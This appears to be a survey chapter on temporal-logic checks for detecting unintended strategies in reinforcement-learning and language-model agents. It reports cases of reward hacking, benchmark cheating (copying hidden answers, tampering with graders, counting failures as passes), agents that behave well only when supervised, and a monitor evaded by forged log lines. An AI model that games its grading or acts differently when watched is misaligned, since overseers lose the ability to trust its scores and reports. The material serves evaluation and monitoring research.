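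A vacuity score doesn't depend on whether the trigger is desirable. Suppose `act` means knocking over a vase and `reset` means sweeping up the pieces. An agent that never knocks over the vase gets the worst possible score, even though anyone would prefer it to one that knocks over the vase and sweeps up.

When two policies perform equally well, Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the one that triggers the rule, because the other's behavior when the rule applies hasn't been observed. That advice would be bad in the vase example. He also suggests adding tests that force the trigger, which works in either case. For example, an engineer could start the agent on the `act` square and check whether it goes on to `reset`.

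A policy that avoids triggering a rule is evading it if the avoidance defeats the rule's purpose. A courier firm wants its couriers to accept parcels, so a courier that refuses them all is evading the rule that accepted parcels must be delivered. The engineer can add `F accepted` (the courier eventually accepts a parcel) to the specification, which this courier would fail, but someone still has to decide which triggers ought to occur.

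An agent can also be evasive without a suspicious vacuity score. If the engineer had written the supervisor rule the other way round, as `G(present → ¬tile)`, the evasive agent and the agent that always takes the detour would both satisfy it on every run, with a score of 0.5. Leike and colleagues compare this problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. During tests, those cars triggered the emissions rules and obeyed them. To catch such an agent, an engineer needs either a rule for unsupervised runs or a way to compare them with supervised runs, such as a hyperproperty.

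### What the experiments leave open

The measurements of vacuity in trained policies come from one study of small worlds with tabular learners. Bacchiani chose them because he could compute satisfaction probabilities and floors exactly. For larger systems, he suggests estimating the vacuity score from sampled runs, but the floor is harder to estimate because it depends on every possible policy, including those nobody has trained.

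Leike and colleagues built each gridworld around a known failure, and Bacchiani wrote his formulas afterwards. The experiments therefore also don't test whether an engineer would think to label the button without already suspecting that the agent will use it to disable its off-switch. An engineer who does suspect this can use `F button` to measure how often it happens.

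## Searching recorded behaviour and learning formulas from it

An engineer without a model of the environment can still record the agent and search the recordings. ASQ-IT, the menu-based system that Amitai and colleagues built, works this way and is meant for people with no training in logic.

### From menus to clips

In early trials, people asked about the agent in their own words, but many of their requests were too vague for a program. One person wanted clips in which the frog "takes time before jumping on a log", without saying how much time. Amitai and colleagues then tried a written template and finally settled on menus with three parts:

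- the labels that hold in the first frame of the clip;
- the labels that hold in the last frame;
- a constraint on what happens in between, for example that a label changes or stays the same.

In the driving simulation, these menus allow 30,000 different queries. For example, a user might want clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind a car. ASQ-IT translates this request into LTLf:

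`lane1 ∧ behind ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane4`

On a finite trace, `F G lane4` means only that the car is in lane 4 in the last frame.

A recording is one long trace, so the system has to work out where a matching clip starts and ends. Suppose the recording has eight frames:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Behind a car | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

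A program could test every possible clip, but there are 36 of them even here, and about 50 million in a recording of 10,000 frames. ASQ-IT instead turns the formula into an automaton and reads the recording at most twice:

1. Reading forwards, it looks for the first frame where a matching clip could end. This is frame 7, where the car first reaches lane 4.
2. Reading backwards from frame 7, it looks for the nearest frame where such a clip could start. In frames 7, 6 and 5 the car is in the wrong lane. In frame 4 it is in lane 1 behind another car, so the clip runs from frame 4 to frame 7.

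The search then continues from frame 8. Searching took 0.19 seconds on average over ten test queries, about half as long as producing the video.

A clip shows that a behaviour occurs, but not how often. ASQ-IT shows up to four matching clips at a time, picked at random, and never shows a run that doesn't match, so users see a failure only if they describe it in their query. One participant in a user study asked for clips that ended in lane 1, hoping to see whether the agent could get there. The experimenter had to explain that the agent reaches lane 1 in every clip that matches this query.

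### Two user studies

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They recruited 40 people online and excluded two who finished unusually quickly. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with four options, in which they matched a video to a query, a description to a query, or a query to a description. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions, and participants did better than chance on all six.

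Most of the mistakes came from people confusing "behind" with "in front of", or misunderstanding the constraint and often ignoring it. Misunderstanding the constraint matters more for temporal queries, because only the constraint describes what happens between the first frame and the last. The study tested only whether people could recognise the right query, which is easier than thinking of a useful one.

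The researchers then gave 13 graduate students a faulty driver to debug, which they had built by joining two policies. The first policy drove normally until the car was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then the second took over and tried to crash. Eight students could search with ASQ-IT. The other five watched a fixed selection of 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that ranks moments by importance.

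After practising on a different agent, each student watched two videos of the faulty driver and suggested what might trigger the crashes. They then used their tool to test these ideas and chose a final answer. An answer scored 3 points if it gave the exact trigger, 2 if it included the exact trigger among several suggestions, 1 if it was partly correct and 0 if it was unrelated.

| | Queries (8 students) | Fixed clips (5 students) |
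|---|---|---|
| Mean starting score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Mean number of videos watched while testing ideas | 30 | 47 |

With so few students, the difference in final answers could easily be due to chance. Suppose the same five students would have found the trigger with either tool. Randomly assigning eight of the 13 students to the query group would still put at least four of those five in it about 32% of the time.

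The change in scores looks more impressive, perhaps partly because the groups started at different levels. Four of the five students with fixed clips had the exact trigger among their first suggestions, compared with two of the eight with queries. Students who start near the top or bottom of a scale have little room to move further in that direction.

The recorded sessions are better evidence that queries help, because they show how students tested their ideas. Three students with fixed clips found the right trigger but gave it up for a more general answer. One complained that watching the same behaviour repeatedly didn't help to refute an idea. A student with ASQ-IT could ask for clips that start above a car in lane 3 and see whether the agent crashed there too. Another started with a mistaken theory about the speed of the cars ahead, ran nine queries, watched 72 videos and ended with the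 exact trigger.

However, the study doesn't show that queries reveal unintended strategies that an agent has learned from a flawed reward. The researchers planted the fault and defined its trigger with two labels from the menus, so the right query was certain to be available. They also told the students that the agent was trying to crash, so the students had to explain a known fault, which is easier than discovering a hidden one. An engineer would probably have noticed this fault from the return, since the normal policy's training emphasised avoiding collisions.

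### Following one rule through training

Recordings from different stages of training can show how a habit develops. In *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to collect a key (50 points), open a door (50) and reach a treasure chest (100). A mean reward of 100 could mean that the agent always stops after the door, or that it reaches the chest in half of its runs and achieves nothing in the rest.

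To separate such cases, Brindise and colleagues checked `G(key → F open_door)` on recorded runs. Their program labels the rule at each time step as active, satisfied, violated or inactive, and "inactive" includes steps where nothing has triggered the rule. In 4 of 25 runs from the 20th round of training, the agent never reached the key. In 20 it took the key but never opened the door, and in 1 it opened the door after taking the key. Five runs therefore satisfied the rule, four of them vacuously, giving a vacuity score of 0.8. By the 40th round, the agent opened the door after taking the key in 11 of 25 runs.

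### Why an expected plan does not occur

Often an engineer expects a particular behaviour and wants to know why it never happens. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, developed a method for such cases, designed for teams of agents. In their example, three robots have to put out a fire, remove an obstacle and rescue a victim. In one possible run of the trained policy, they complete the tasks in this order:

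1. Robots II and III put out the fire.
2. Robots I and II remove the obstacle.
3. Robots I and III rescue the victim.

A user might instead expect robots I and II to remove the obstacle first, robot I to rescue the victim alone, and robots II and III to deal with the fire last. The method turns this plan into a formula:

`P>0[F(obstacle_I_II ∧ F(victim_I ∧ F fire_II_III))]`

The formula is true if the policy has any chance of completing these tasks in this order. It belongs to PCTL*, an extension of PCTL that allows any LTL formula inside the probability operator.

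To check the formula, the method builds a simplified model from sampled runs. Each state records only which robot has completed which task, and the transition probabilities are estimated by counting transitions in the samples. If no path in the model fits the plan, the program runs the policy again from the state where it has followed the most of the plan so far. Boggess and colleagues allowed ten such runs of up to 50 steps in their experiments. A single run that follows the plan proves that the plan is possible, but ten more runs can easily miss a plan that the policy rarely follows.

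If the plan still seems impossible, the program finds the first task that fails and compares the states in which the robots have completed that task with all the others. It reduces the difference to a short condition and puts it into words. In this example, the first explanation is that the robots must put out the fire before they can remove the obstacle. The program corrects that part of the plan and checks again. The second explanation is that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. With both corrections the plan is feasible, so the program stops.

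In a user study by Boggess and colleagues, 88 people saw explanations from this method and from an older one that the researchers had adapted. They then judged whether a new plan was feasible, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". On average, they got 3.1 of 4 questions right with the new explanations and 0.6 with the old ones. Random guessing would give 1.3, so the old explanations seem to have misled people or left them unsure. The old explanations covered only the first failure in each plan, and nobody could answer the published example correctly without knowing the second. The study shows that complete explanations are better than incomplete ones. It doesn't show that people can use temporal queries to find faults, because the researchers chose all the queries beforehand.

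The method has two weaknesses for finding unintended strategies. It relies on the reward to detect when an agent has completed a task, so a robot that earned the reward without putting out a fire would count as having put it out. The word "must" in an explanation can also be misleading, since the model contains only the policy's observed behaviour. The explanation would be the same whether the robots cannot remove the obstacle first or simply never do. To tell which, an engineer would have to check what other policies can do in the same environment.

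### Filling the gap in a formula

ASQ-IT's students had to guess the trigger before they could test it. In query checking, the engineer instead leaves the trigger blank, as in `G(? → F crash)`, and the tool looks for conditions that always lead to a crash. Chan's original algorithm covered a class of queries that each have a single strongest answer, and Bruns and Godefroid extended the approach to more queries in *Temporal Logic Query Checking* (2001). Both methods work on models. Huang and Cleaveland's version works on recordings, so it suits an engineer who has only a simulator.

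Suppose there are two recorded runs of the faulty driver:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | no labels | `lane2` | `lane2`, `above` | `lane2` | `crash` |
| Run 2 | no labels | `lane2` | `above` | no labels | (run over) |

The second run never ends in a crash, so it rules out every condition that occurs in it: no labels, `lane2` alone and `above` alone. Apart from a crash that has already happened, the only remaining condition is `lane2 ∧ above`, the planted trigger.

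The answer depends heavily on which runs the engineer has recorded. If the car in run 2 had never been above another car, the most general answer would have been `above`. The recordings would then contain no example of `above` without `lane2`, and a condition that never occurs satisfies the formula vacuously. A student in the debugging study faced the same choice after watching two videos and suggested both "above" and "lane 2 and above".

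Listing every possible answer quickly becomes impractical, because even five labels can form about four billion conditions with different meanings. Huang and Cleaveland instead build an automaton that still has the gap in it, then work out which conditions would block every path on which a recording violates the formula.

The engineer also has to choose the formula's structure around the gap. *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) relaxes this requirement by letting the engineer leave out operators as well as conditions.

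A more serious limitation is that the formula has to be true of every recording. If a single run stopped after the trigger but before the crash, the tool would reject the correct formula. Random policies or environments will often produce such exceptions.

### Learning what separates two groups of policies

Probabilities make it possible to tolerate exceptions. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, presented PriTL, a tool that starts from two groups of policies, one desirable and one undesirable, and looks for a short formula that is true of the first group and false of the second. It needs the induced Markov chain of each policy, so it can't work from recordings alone. The search has three steps:

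1. List LTL formulas from the shortest upwards, leaving out duplicates such as `F F a`, which means the same as `F a`.
2. Compute each formula's satisfaction probability for every policy. If the lowest value among the desirable policies exceeds the highest among the undesirable ones by more than 0.05, return the formula with a threshold halfway between the two.
3. If no single formula is enough, combine several with "and" or "or".

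For couriers A and B, the shortest formulas are `restricted`, `delivered` and their negations. These describe only the depot, where both couriers start, so they don't separate the two. The next formulas add one of the operators X, F and G. Three of them, `F delivered`, `G ¬restricted` and `X ¬restricted`, have probability 1 for courier A and 0.5 for courier B. PriTL returns every formula tied for best, so it would report all three with a threshold of 0.75. The engineer would learn about both the missed deliveries and the corridor without having suspected either.

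The engineer also doesn't have to know which courier is the bad one. If the groups were swapped, the same search would return `F restricted`, `G ¬delivered` and `X restricted`, each with a threshold of 0.25.

Roy and colleagues tested PriTL on a slippery version of FrozenLake with two campsites, a and b. They trained ten desirable policies to reach campsite a without falling into a hole, and ten undesirable ones simply to reach campsite a. In 1.8 seconds, PriTL returned

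`P>0.76[G ¬hole]`

after testing 24 formulas: the three labels and their negations, and each of these six with one of the three operators. The result doesn't include the campsite because both groups had learned to go there. A harder case, in which the desirable policies visited both campsites and the undesirable ones had trained to visit only one, took 24 seconds.

This experiment is closer to reward hacking than ASQ-IT's planted fault, because the undesirable policies learned their behaviour from an objective that omitted the holes. But the researchers knew about the omission, and `hole` was one of only three labels.

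A formula that separates the groups may also leave out part of what the task requires. In another test, the agent had to visit campsite a and then campsite b, and PriTL compared well-trained policies with partly trained ones. From ten policies, it learned only that the well-trained ones almost always reach b. With more policies, it added that they almost always reach a. Neither formula includes the order of the visits, because a simpler difference was enough to tell the groups apart. If an agent has an unintended strategy, PriTL may likewise find only a symptom of it, leaving the engineer to work out the strategy itself.

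Roy and colleagues also used PriTL to compare two versions of a protocol for exchanging secrets. With more than five secrets, it found no formula of up to six symbols that separated the versions. Because the search is exhaustive within its limits, this result rules out any formula of that size that nests at most two temporal operators and whose probability differs by more than 0.05 between the versions.

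### Describing a strategy without bad examples

An earlier paper, *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022), compared an agent with a randomly acting one instead of a group of undesirable policies. The agents commanded small armies in the strategy game StarCraft II and had to destroy the enemy's command centre.

The researchers described each moment of play with 51 features, such as whether the enemy had tanks or whether the agent's units were advancing. A program sorted the recorded games into clusters with similar patterns of behaviour. For each cluster, it then filled in two templates:

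- at some point a condition holds, and the agent then takes a certain action for some time;
- the agent takes a certain action until it reaches a goal.

`G advance` requires an agent to advance at every step, so an agent that advances in 95% of steps doesn't satisfy it. To allow exceptions, Sequeira and colleagues took "for some time" to require the action in only a chosen share of the steps, between 70% and 100%.

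To rank the results, the program compares p, the share of the agent's games in which a formula is true, with q, the same share for the random agent. If p is at least as large as q, the score is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A formula that is true in 90% of the agent's games scores 0.79 if it is true in 30% of the random games, and 0.04 if it is true in 80% of them.

The method worked well on an expert program whose rules the researchers had written. For example, in games with a clear path to the command centre, it found the rule that the expert attacks directly if there are no defenders. But the researchers had chosen the features partly with these rules in mind.

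The trained agent destroyed the command centre in 13% of games, compared with 52% for the expert and 4% for the random agent. In its largest cluster, which contained 535 of the 900 games analysed, it usually tried to capture a minor target, then wandered around the middle of the map and seemed to avoid the enemy. This could be an evasive strategy, since the reward subtracts points for lost units, or the agent may not have learned to win. The clustering helped Sequeira and colleagues find this pattern, but they recognised it from replays and maps of the units' movements, not from the temporal formulas. Comparison with a random agent can also miss this behaviour, because a random agent wanders aimlessly too.

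*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes a way to approximate a policy with logical rules learned from its recorded states and actions. The user still has to define the facts and actions the rules can contain.

### What the engineer still has to know

A common complaint about temporal queries is that an engineer has to know what to ask. The methods differ in how much they require besides labels:

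| Method | The engineer also supplies | The method returns |
|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | a complete query | matching clips |
| Boggess and colleagues | an expected order of tasks | "feasible", or reasons why not |
| Query checking | a formula with a gap | the missing condition |
| PriTL | two groups of policies | a formula that separates them |
| Sequeira and colleagues | templates and a random agent | typical conditions, actions and goals |

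The methods in the last two rows come closest to answering the complaint, because the engineer doesn't have to suspect a particular behaviour. None of them removes the need for labels, so a strategy that depends on an unlabelled fact stays hidden.

The need for bad examples is easier to avoid. PriTL's algorithm requires two groups, but neither has to be bad. An engineer could compare policies from before and after a sudden jump in return, or two sets of policies with the same return but different training methods. Most differences would be harmless, and a person would have to decide which ones matter.

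Small groups of policies can also differ by chance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each formula is true of each policy. The probability that a formula is true of all five policies in one group and false of all five in another is then 1 in 1,024. PriTL's harder FrozenLake case has 7,314 available formulas, so a search through them would find, on average, about seven that separate the groups by chance. With ten policies in each group, the expected number falls to about 0.007.

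None of these studies found a strategy that was both unknown to the researchers beforehand and hidden by the agent's high return. The fault in ASQ-IT was planted, PriTL's undesirable policies came from deliberately weakened objectives, and the StarCraft agent's low success rate was enough to show that something was wrong.

A different approach is to learn what the engineer wants instead of what the agent does. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) introduces a program that shows a person short traces and asks whether each is acceptable. The program keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the answers so far. To choose the next trace, it takes two formulas from the list and looks for a trace that satisfies only one of them, so each answer rules out at least one formula.

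In one example, a robot should deliver each object before picking up the next. At one stage, the program's candidate formula only requires some delivery after every pickup. The program generates a trace with two pickups followed by one delivery, the user rejects it, and the program discards the looser formula. It found the right formula after 16 answers and one hint in ordinary language, or after 20 answers without the hint.

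The program generates bad examples, possibly including some the engineer would never have thought of, so the engineer doesn't need to collect them. The program identified all 36 test formulas when it compared all the candidates. On average it needed about six answers beyond an initial ten, or between two and three when it generated only traces possible in a given environment. But the answers came from a simulated user who made no mistakes, and real people may be less consistent. The labels are again fixed in advance. After the program finds the formula, the engineer still has to check the trained policy against it, on a model or on recorded runs.

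## Temporal checks on the action logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a text-generating AI model connected to tools, such as programs that search files, run code or send emails. At each step the model reads everything that has happened so far, then calls another tool or gives its answer. The agent's state therefore includes the whole conversation, every file it might change and every website it might open. Engineers can't list all these states or their transition probabilities, so they can't build an induced Markov chain for the agent.

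Engineers have logs of the tools the agent called, the arguments it gave them and the results. A log is a finite trace, so LTLf applies to it. The share of logs that satisfy a formula is an estimate of the formula's satisfaction probability.

### How often language-model agents hack their rewards

Most measurements come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with automatic grading. The score plays the part of the reward. In 2026 researchers reported rates of reward hacking from under 1% to over 75%, partly because they set different traps and counted different things:

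- *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents long engineering tasks and hides how it will grade them. Its developers checked every run for attempts to cheat, successful or not.
- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, used multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step.
- Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the company also counts overstepping. For example, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using.
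- *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts runs in which an agent reached its answer without doing the work.
- *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks.

| Source | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| *OWE-Bench* | 1.3% overall, 5.3% for the worst of 14 models |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% to 13.9% across 13 models |
| Gray Swan, Faisal | 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
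| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | about one in eight for Opus and Sonnet, half for GPT-Sol |
| *BAITBENCH* | 20.8% to 76.1% across seven models |

Cheating rates also change quickly from one model to the next. In Gray Swan's test, the seven models that cheat least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. But an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had cheated more than any other public model tested by the evaluator METR, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Estimates of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

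Similar log entries can also mean different things. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 coding tasks and searched the runs for suspicious patterns. On one task, runs from all eight models matched the same pattern, but the paper concludes that the models were doing ordinary engineering.

### Language models in gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tests language models in text versions of the safety gridworlds, where researchers know the hidden performance measure exactly. Four models received the grid as symbols and a list of possible actions, but no description of the goal or the rewards. Each model played 100 runs in each world, with up to 50 steps per run.

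In the supervisor world, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden measure. The two differ only when the agent crosses the forbidden tile unsupervised, which costs 30 points on the hidden measure and nothing on the visible one. If the agent crosses at most once per run, the gap of 14.7 gives an estimate for a temporal query:

`P=?[F(absent ∧ tile)]` ≈ 14.7/30 = 0.49

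The supervisor is absent in about half of the runs, so the model crossed the tile in nearly every unsupervised run. The gap does not show what the model did under supervision. According to the paper, all four models preferred the short route with or without the supervisor present, so they broke the rule without being evasive.

The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Before training these models scored poorly on both measures, with no such gap between them. After training, the largest one averaged about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden measure. A gap of 15 again means that it crossed the tile in practically every unsupervised run, but this time the visible average points to evasion. If c is the share of supervised runs in which the model crosses, its average can be at most

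0.5 × 47 + 0.5 × (17c + 41(1 − c)) = 44 − 12c

An average of 40 therefore means that c is at most about a third. The model seems to have learned to take the detour mainly when the supervisor is present. The averages are approximate and training had not finished, so running `P=?[F(present ∧ tile)]` on the logs would be a better test.

The Boat Race world rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, although the designers want it to complete laps. In one run, from step 36 onwards, GPT-5-mini kept moving onto an arrow tile and back again. It wrote in its reasoning that it was oscillating, but carried on. The trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters repeated the same loop, with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. The CoastRunners formula needs only new labels to match this behaviour: `F(arrow1 ∧ X(¬arrow2 U arrow1))`.

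An agent can also satisfy a query because it misunderstood its environment. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the hidden measure. Its reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked onto it, and concluded after the shutdown that it "must have been picked up". A run like this satisfies `G ¬button`, and no formula about the agent's movements could reveal the misunderstanding.

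### Rules about tool calls

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a temporal language for logs of tool calls. Each event consists of a tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run. For example, the rule `G(search → F cite)` requires the agent to cite something at some point after every search.

With ordinary LTLf, an engineer would need a separate label for every file, and nobody knows beforehand which files an agent will open. AgentLTL solves this by borrowing quantifiers from first-order logic:

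`∀x ∈ files. G(read(x) → F write(x))`

This formula requires the agent to write back every file it reads. The program collects the file names from the log and checks one ordinary formula for each name, so it checks two for a run involving two files.

An engineer can give each rule a weight and combine the verdicts into a compliance score:

score = 1 − (weight of the violated rules)/(weight of all rules)

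If three rules have weights 3, 2 and 1, an agent that breaks only the second scores 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67. Like a return, the score can be the same for different violations. An agent that breaks only the first rule scores 0.5, and so does one that breaks both the second and the third, so it is worth keeping the verdict on each rule as well.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on tasks in which simple arithmetic tools had to run in a set order. Correct final answers were a poor guide to whether a model had followed the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.874 against 0.735) but answered correctly in only 43.3% of runs. Some models broke the order by sending several calls at once when they should have waited for each result, which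 isn't necessarily cheating.

### Answers with no source in the log

One AgentLTL rule comes closer to detecting an unintended strategy. It requires every file path, identifier and number in the agent's answer to appear in the output of an earlier tool call. An agent that answers from memory violates the rule, even if the answer is right.

Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 collections of Python code. The models could list folders and read files. Half of the runs used an ordinary prompt, and the other half told the model to answer only from what it had found or else refuse. Averaged over the models and prompts, the 1,917 runs divide as follows:

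| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the rule | 1.9% | 18.9% |
| Violates the rule | 35.7% | 43.5% |

Only about 9% of the answers that satisfied the rule were correct, compared with 45% of those that violated it. Many of the answers that satisfied it were refusals such as "I could not find it", which count as incorrect but satisfy the rule vacuously because they name no files. Elkoussy and Perez report that refusals accounted for most of the improvement from the stricter prompt in the two larger models. An engineer can prevent refusals from satisfying the rule by also requiring the answer to name at least one file.

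With the ordinary prompt, the two larger models answered about half of the questions correctly, and all of those correct answers violated the rule. Elkoussy and Perez believe that the models were recalling code from their training data, because correct answers under this prompt fell from 52% for popular code to 24% for obscure code. They acknowledge that popular projects may also differ in size and complexity. Requiring names to match exactly could also reject a well-supported answer. For example, if one call lists the folder `src` and another lists `utils.py` inside it, the full path `src/utils.py` may never appear in any output.

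They then compared the rule with a judge, a language model that read each log and decided whether it supported every claim in the answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, which sounds good but is close to chance. The rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, so independent verdicts at those rates would agree 75.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, comes to

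(0.776 − 0.754)/(1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

The percentages Elkoussy and Perez report imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both the judge and the rule, and that the judge accepted another 4% that violated the rule. This contradicts their conclusion that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. If every answer the judge accepted had also satisfied the rule, the two would have agreed on 85.5% of runs. Without human labels, we can't tell which was right more often.

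Tracing a single value seems to be easier. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes a detector, based largely on a language-model judge, that looks for answers matching a reference value that the agent never read or computed. To test it, the researchers inserted the correct value into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 runs in which the value had no source, and only 2 of 45 in which code the agent ran had produced it.

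### A model of the grading process

Nobody can model everything a language-model agent might do, but the process that turns its work into a score is much simpler. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, modelled that process as a fixed sequence: set up the task, let the agent work, hand over its results, grade them, collect the score and release any feedback. They wrote the model in TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic, with six conditions that must always hold:

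| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent never sees protected material, such as hidden answers |
| Authority | The agent never changes anything that belongs to the grader |
| Handoff | Only the declared results reach the grader |
| Reward source | The score comes from the grader's own output |
| Failure handling | A crash or timeout never counts as a pass |
| Release and reset | Feedback and leftover files don't leak protected information or affect later runs |

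A model checker searched the model's reachable states and confirmed that safe settings rule out violations and unsafe ones produce counterexamples. It also confirmed that an honest agent can still finish the task. This last check was needed because a grading process that blocked every agent would satisfy all six conditions vacuously.

A seventh condition, that the accepted work does what the task intended, requires judgement. In one run, an agent found a public copy of the hidden answers and submitted them in the required format. Another agent solved the same task honestly and received the same reward. Nothing about the first agent's file or its handoff was irregular, so detecting the cheating required recognising what the agent had downloaded. BenchShield leaves such judgements to language models, each of which sees only the relevant part of the evidence.

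To study real cases, Zheng and colleagues started with more than 31,000 public runs from three benchmarks. They kept runs with complete records on fixed versions of the tasks, and three people reviewed each one. Of the resulting 456 runs, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking. The runs are not a random sample, so this percentage does not estimate how common reward hacking is. About 84% of the runs come from a single benchmark, and the collection includes exploits that researchers deliberately provoked.

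The collection is more useful for showing how exploits unfold. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done some legitimate work, and the median first success came at 76%. Many exploits had several stages. Most often, the agent first gained control of something the grader relied on, and then either the score came from an unreliable source or the grader counted a failure as a pass. A formula such as `F(control ∧ F false_pass)` can describe this kind of sequence, but a check of only the starting files or the final answer would miss part of it.

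### Infrastructure records and transcripts

BenchShield's records come from the system that runs the benchmark, so they include facts that the agent's transcript lacks, such as which files the grader received and where the score came from. Zheng and colleagues tested whether these records can separate a run that uses a weakness from one that merely takes place on a vulnerable task:

| Kind of run | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
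|---|---|---|---|
| Task's own reference solution | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent on a vulnerable task | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replay of a known exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The reported accuracy of 96% is 121 correct verdicts out of the 126 runs that received one. Counting the 18 runs without a verdict as failures lowers it to 84%. BenchShield never certified an exploit as clean, but the replayed exploits came from the same collection of 456 runs. The accuracy is also for the whole system, including the language models that judge meaning, which were needed in some cases. For example, one agent submitted a program that would make its own test easier once the grader ran it. The agent's recorded actions were all permitted edits to its own files, so checking the six conditions revealed nothing, and the trick could be found only by reading the program.

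In a separate test, a language model received the task, the transcript and the final score, but not the infrastructure records, and judged whether the agent had hacked its reward. It was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the runs without exploits.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that transcripts carry too little information, but that alone would not explain the judge's 36% accuracy. Random guessing would give about 50%, at least if the sample contained equal numbers of transcripts with and without reward hacking, as the error rates suggest, so the judge was misreading something. It may have used a different definition of reward hacking from the human reviewers, who also counted failed attempts, or the sample may have contained unusually deceptive cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a language-model judge highly effective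 on programming tasks when the cases were unambiguous.

The contrast between 96% and 36% therefore doesn't measure what temporal logic adds. The judge is not a temporal monitor, was tested on different runs, and had to answer every time, while BenchShield could abstain. A fair comparison would apply the same temporal rules to the same runs, once with the infrastructure records and once with only the transcripts, and would also give both sets of evidence to the judge.

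The narrower claim that some facts are missing from transcripts has better support. In many of the 456 runs, the agent tried something that the grader ignored. The human reviewers could establish this only because they still had the grader's output.

### False alarms and missing data

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested temporal rules in isolation by running an existing monitoring program, MonPoly, on logs from published security benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly test whether an attacker can mislead an agent, for example with instructions hidden in an email, so the results concern harmful actions in general, not reward hacking.

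Each of the study's five rules requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting something or sending money. On AgentDojo, the largest of the benchmarks, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. At those rates, if one run in a hundred contained a successful attack and the rest were harmless, only about 2% of flagged runs would contain an attack.

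The false alarms occur because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo logs contains an approval. The user writes a single message at the start and never gets another turn, so an agent that takes a risky action can't satisfy the rule. The monitor therefore flags every such action, as a list of forbidden tools would, and the temporal part of the formula doesn't affect the result.

Approvals are scarce in some agent logs, but not in all. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose agents must ask before changing anything, 52.5% of the logs contain an approval before a change. None of the three security benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues examined records times, so the researchers could test rules such as "consent within the last 24 hours" only on logs they had written themselves. They recommend recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, an identifier for any approval, and the state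 before and after the event.

AgentDojo's banking tasks provided only 25 harmless runs, and the general rule against unapproved payments flagged 11 of them (44%). A more specific rule used earlier account data to flag only payments to recipients who had not appeared there. It reduced the false alarms to 6 (24%), but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

However, the more specific rule was easy to evade. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each log that made the attacker look like a known recipient, and 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged then passed. They repaired the rule so that it accepts only answers to lookups the agent actually made, and none of the added lines worked against the new version. On unaltered logs the two versions behave identically, with the same detection and false alarms, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the weakness.

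Incorrect labels also caused errors. The monitor identified approvals by searching tool names for certain strings of letters, and one of these, "ack", matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

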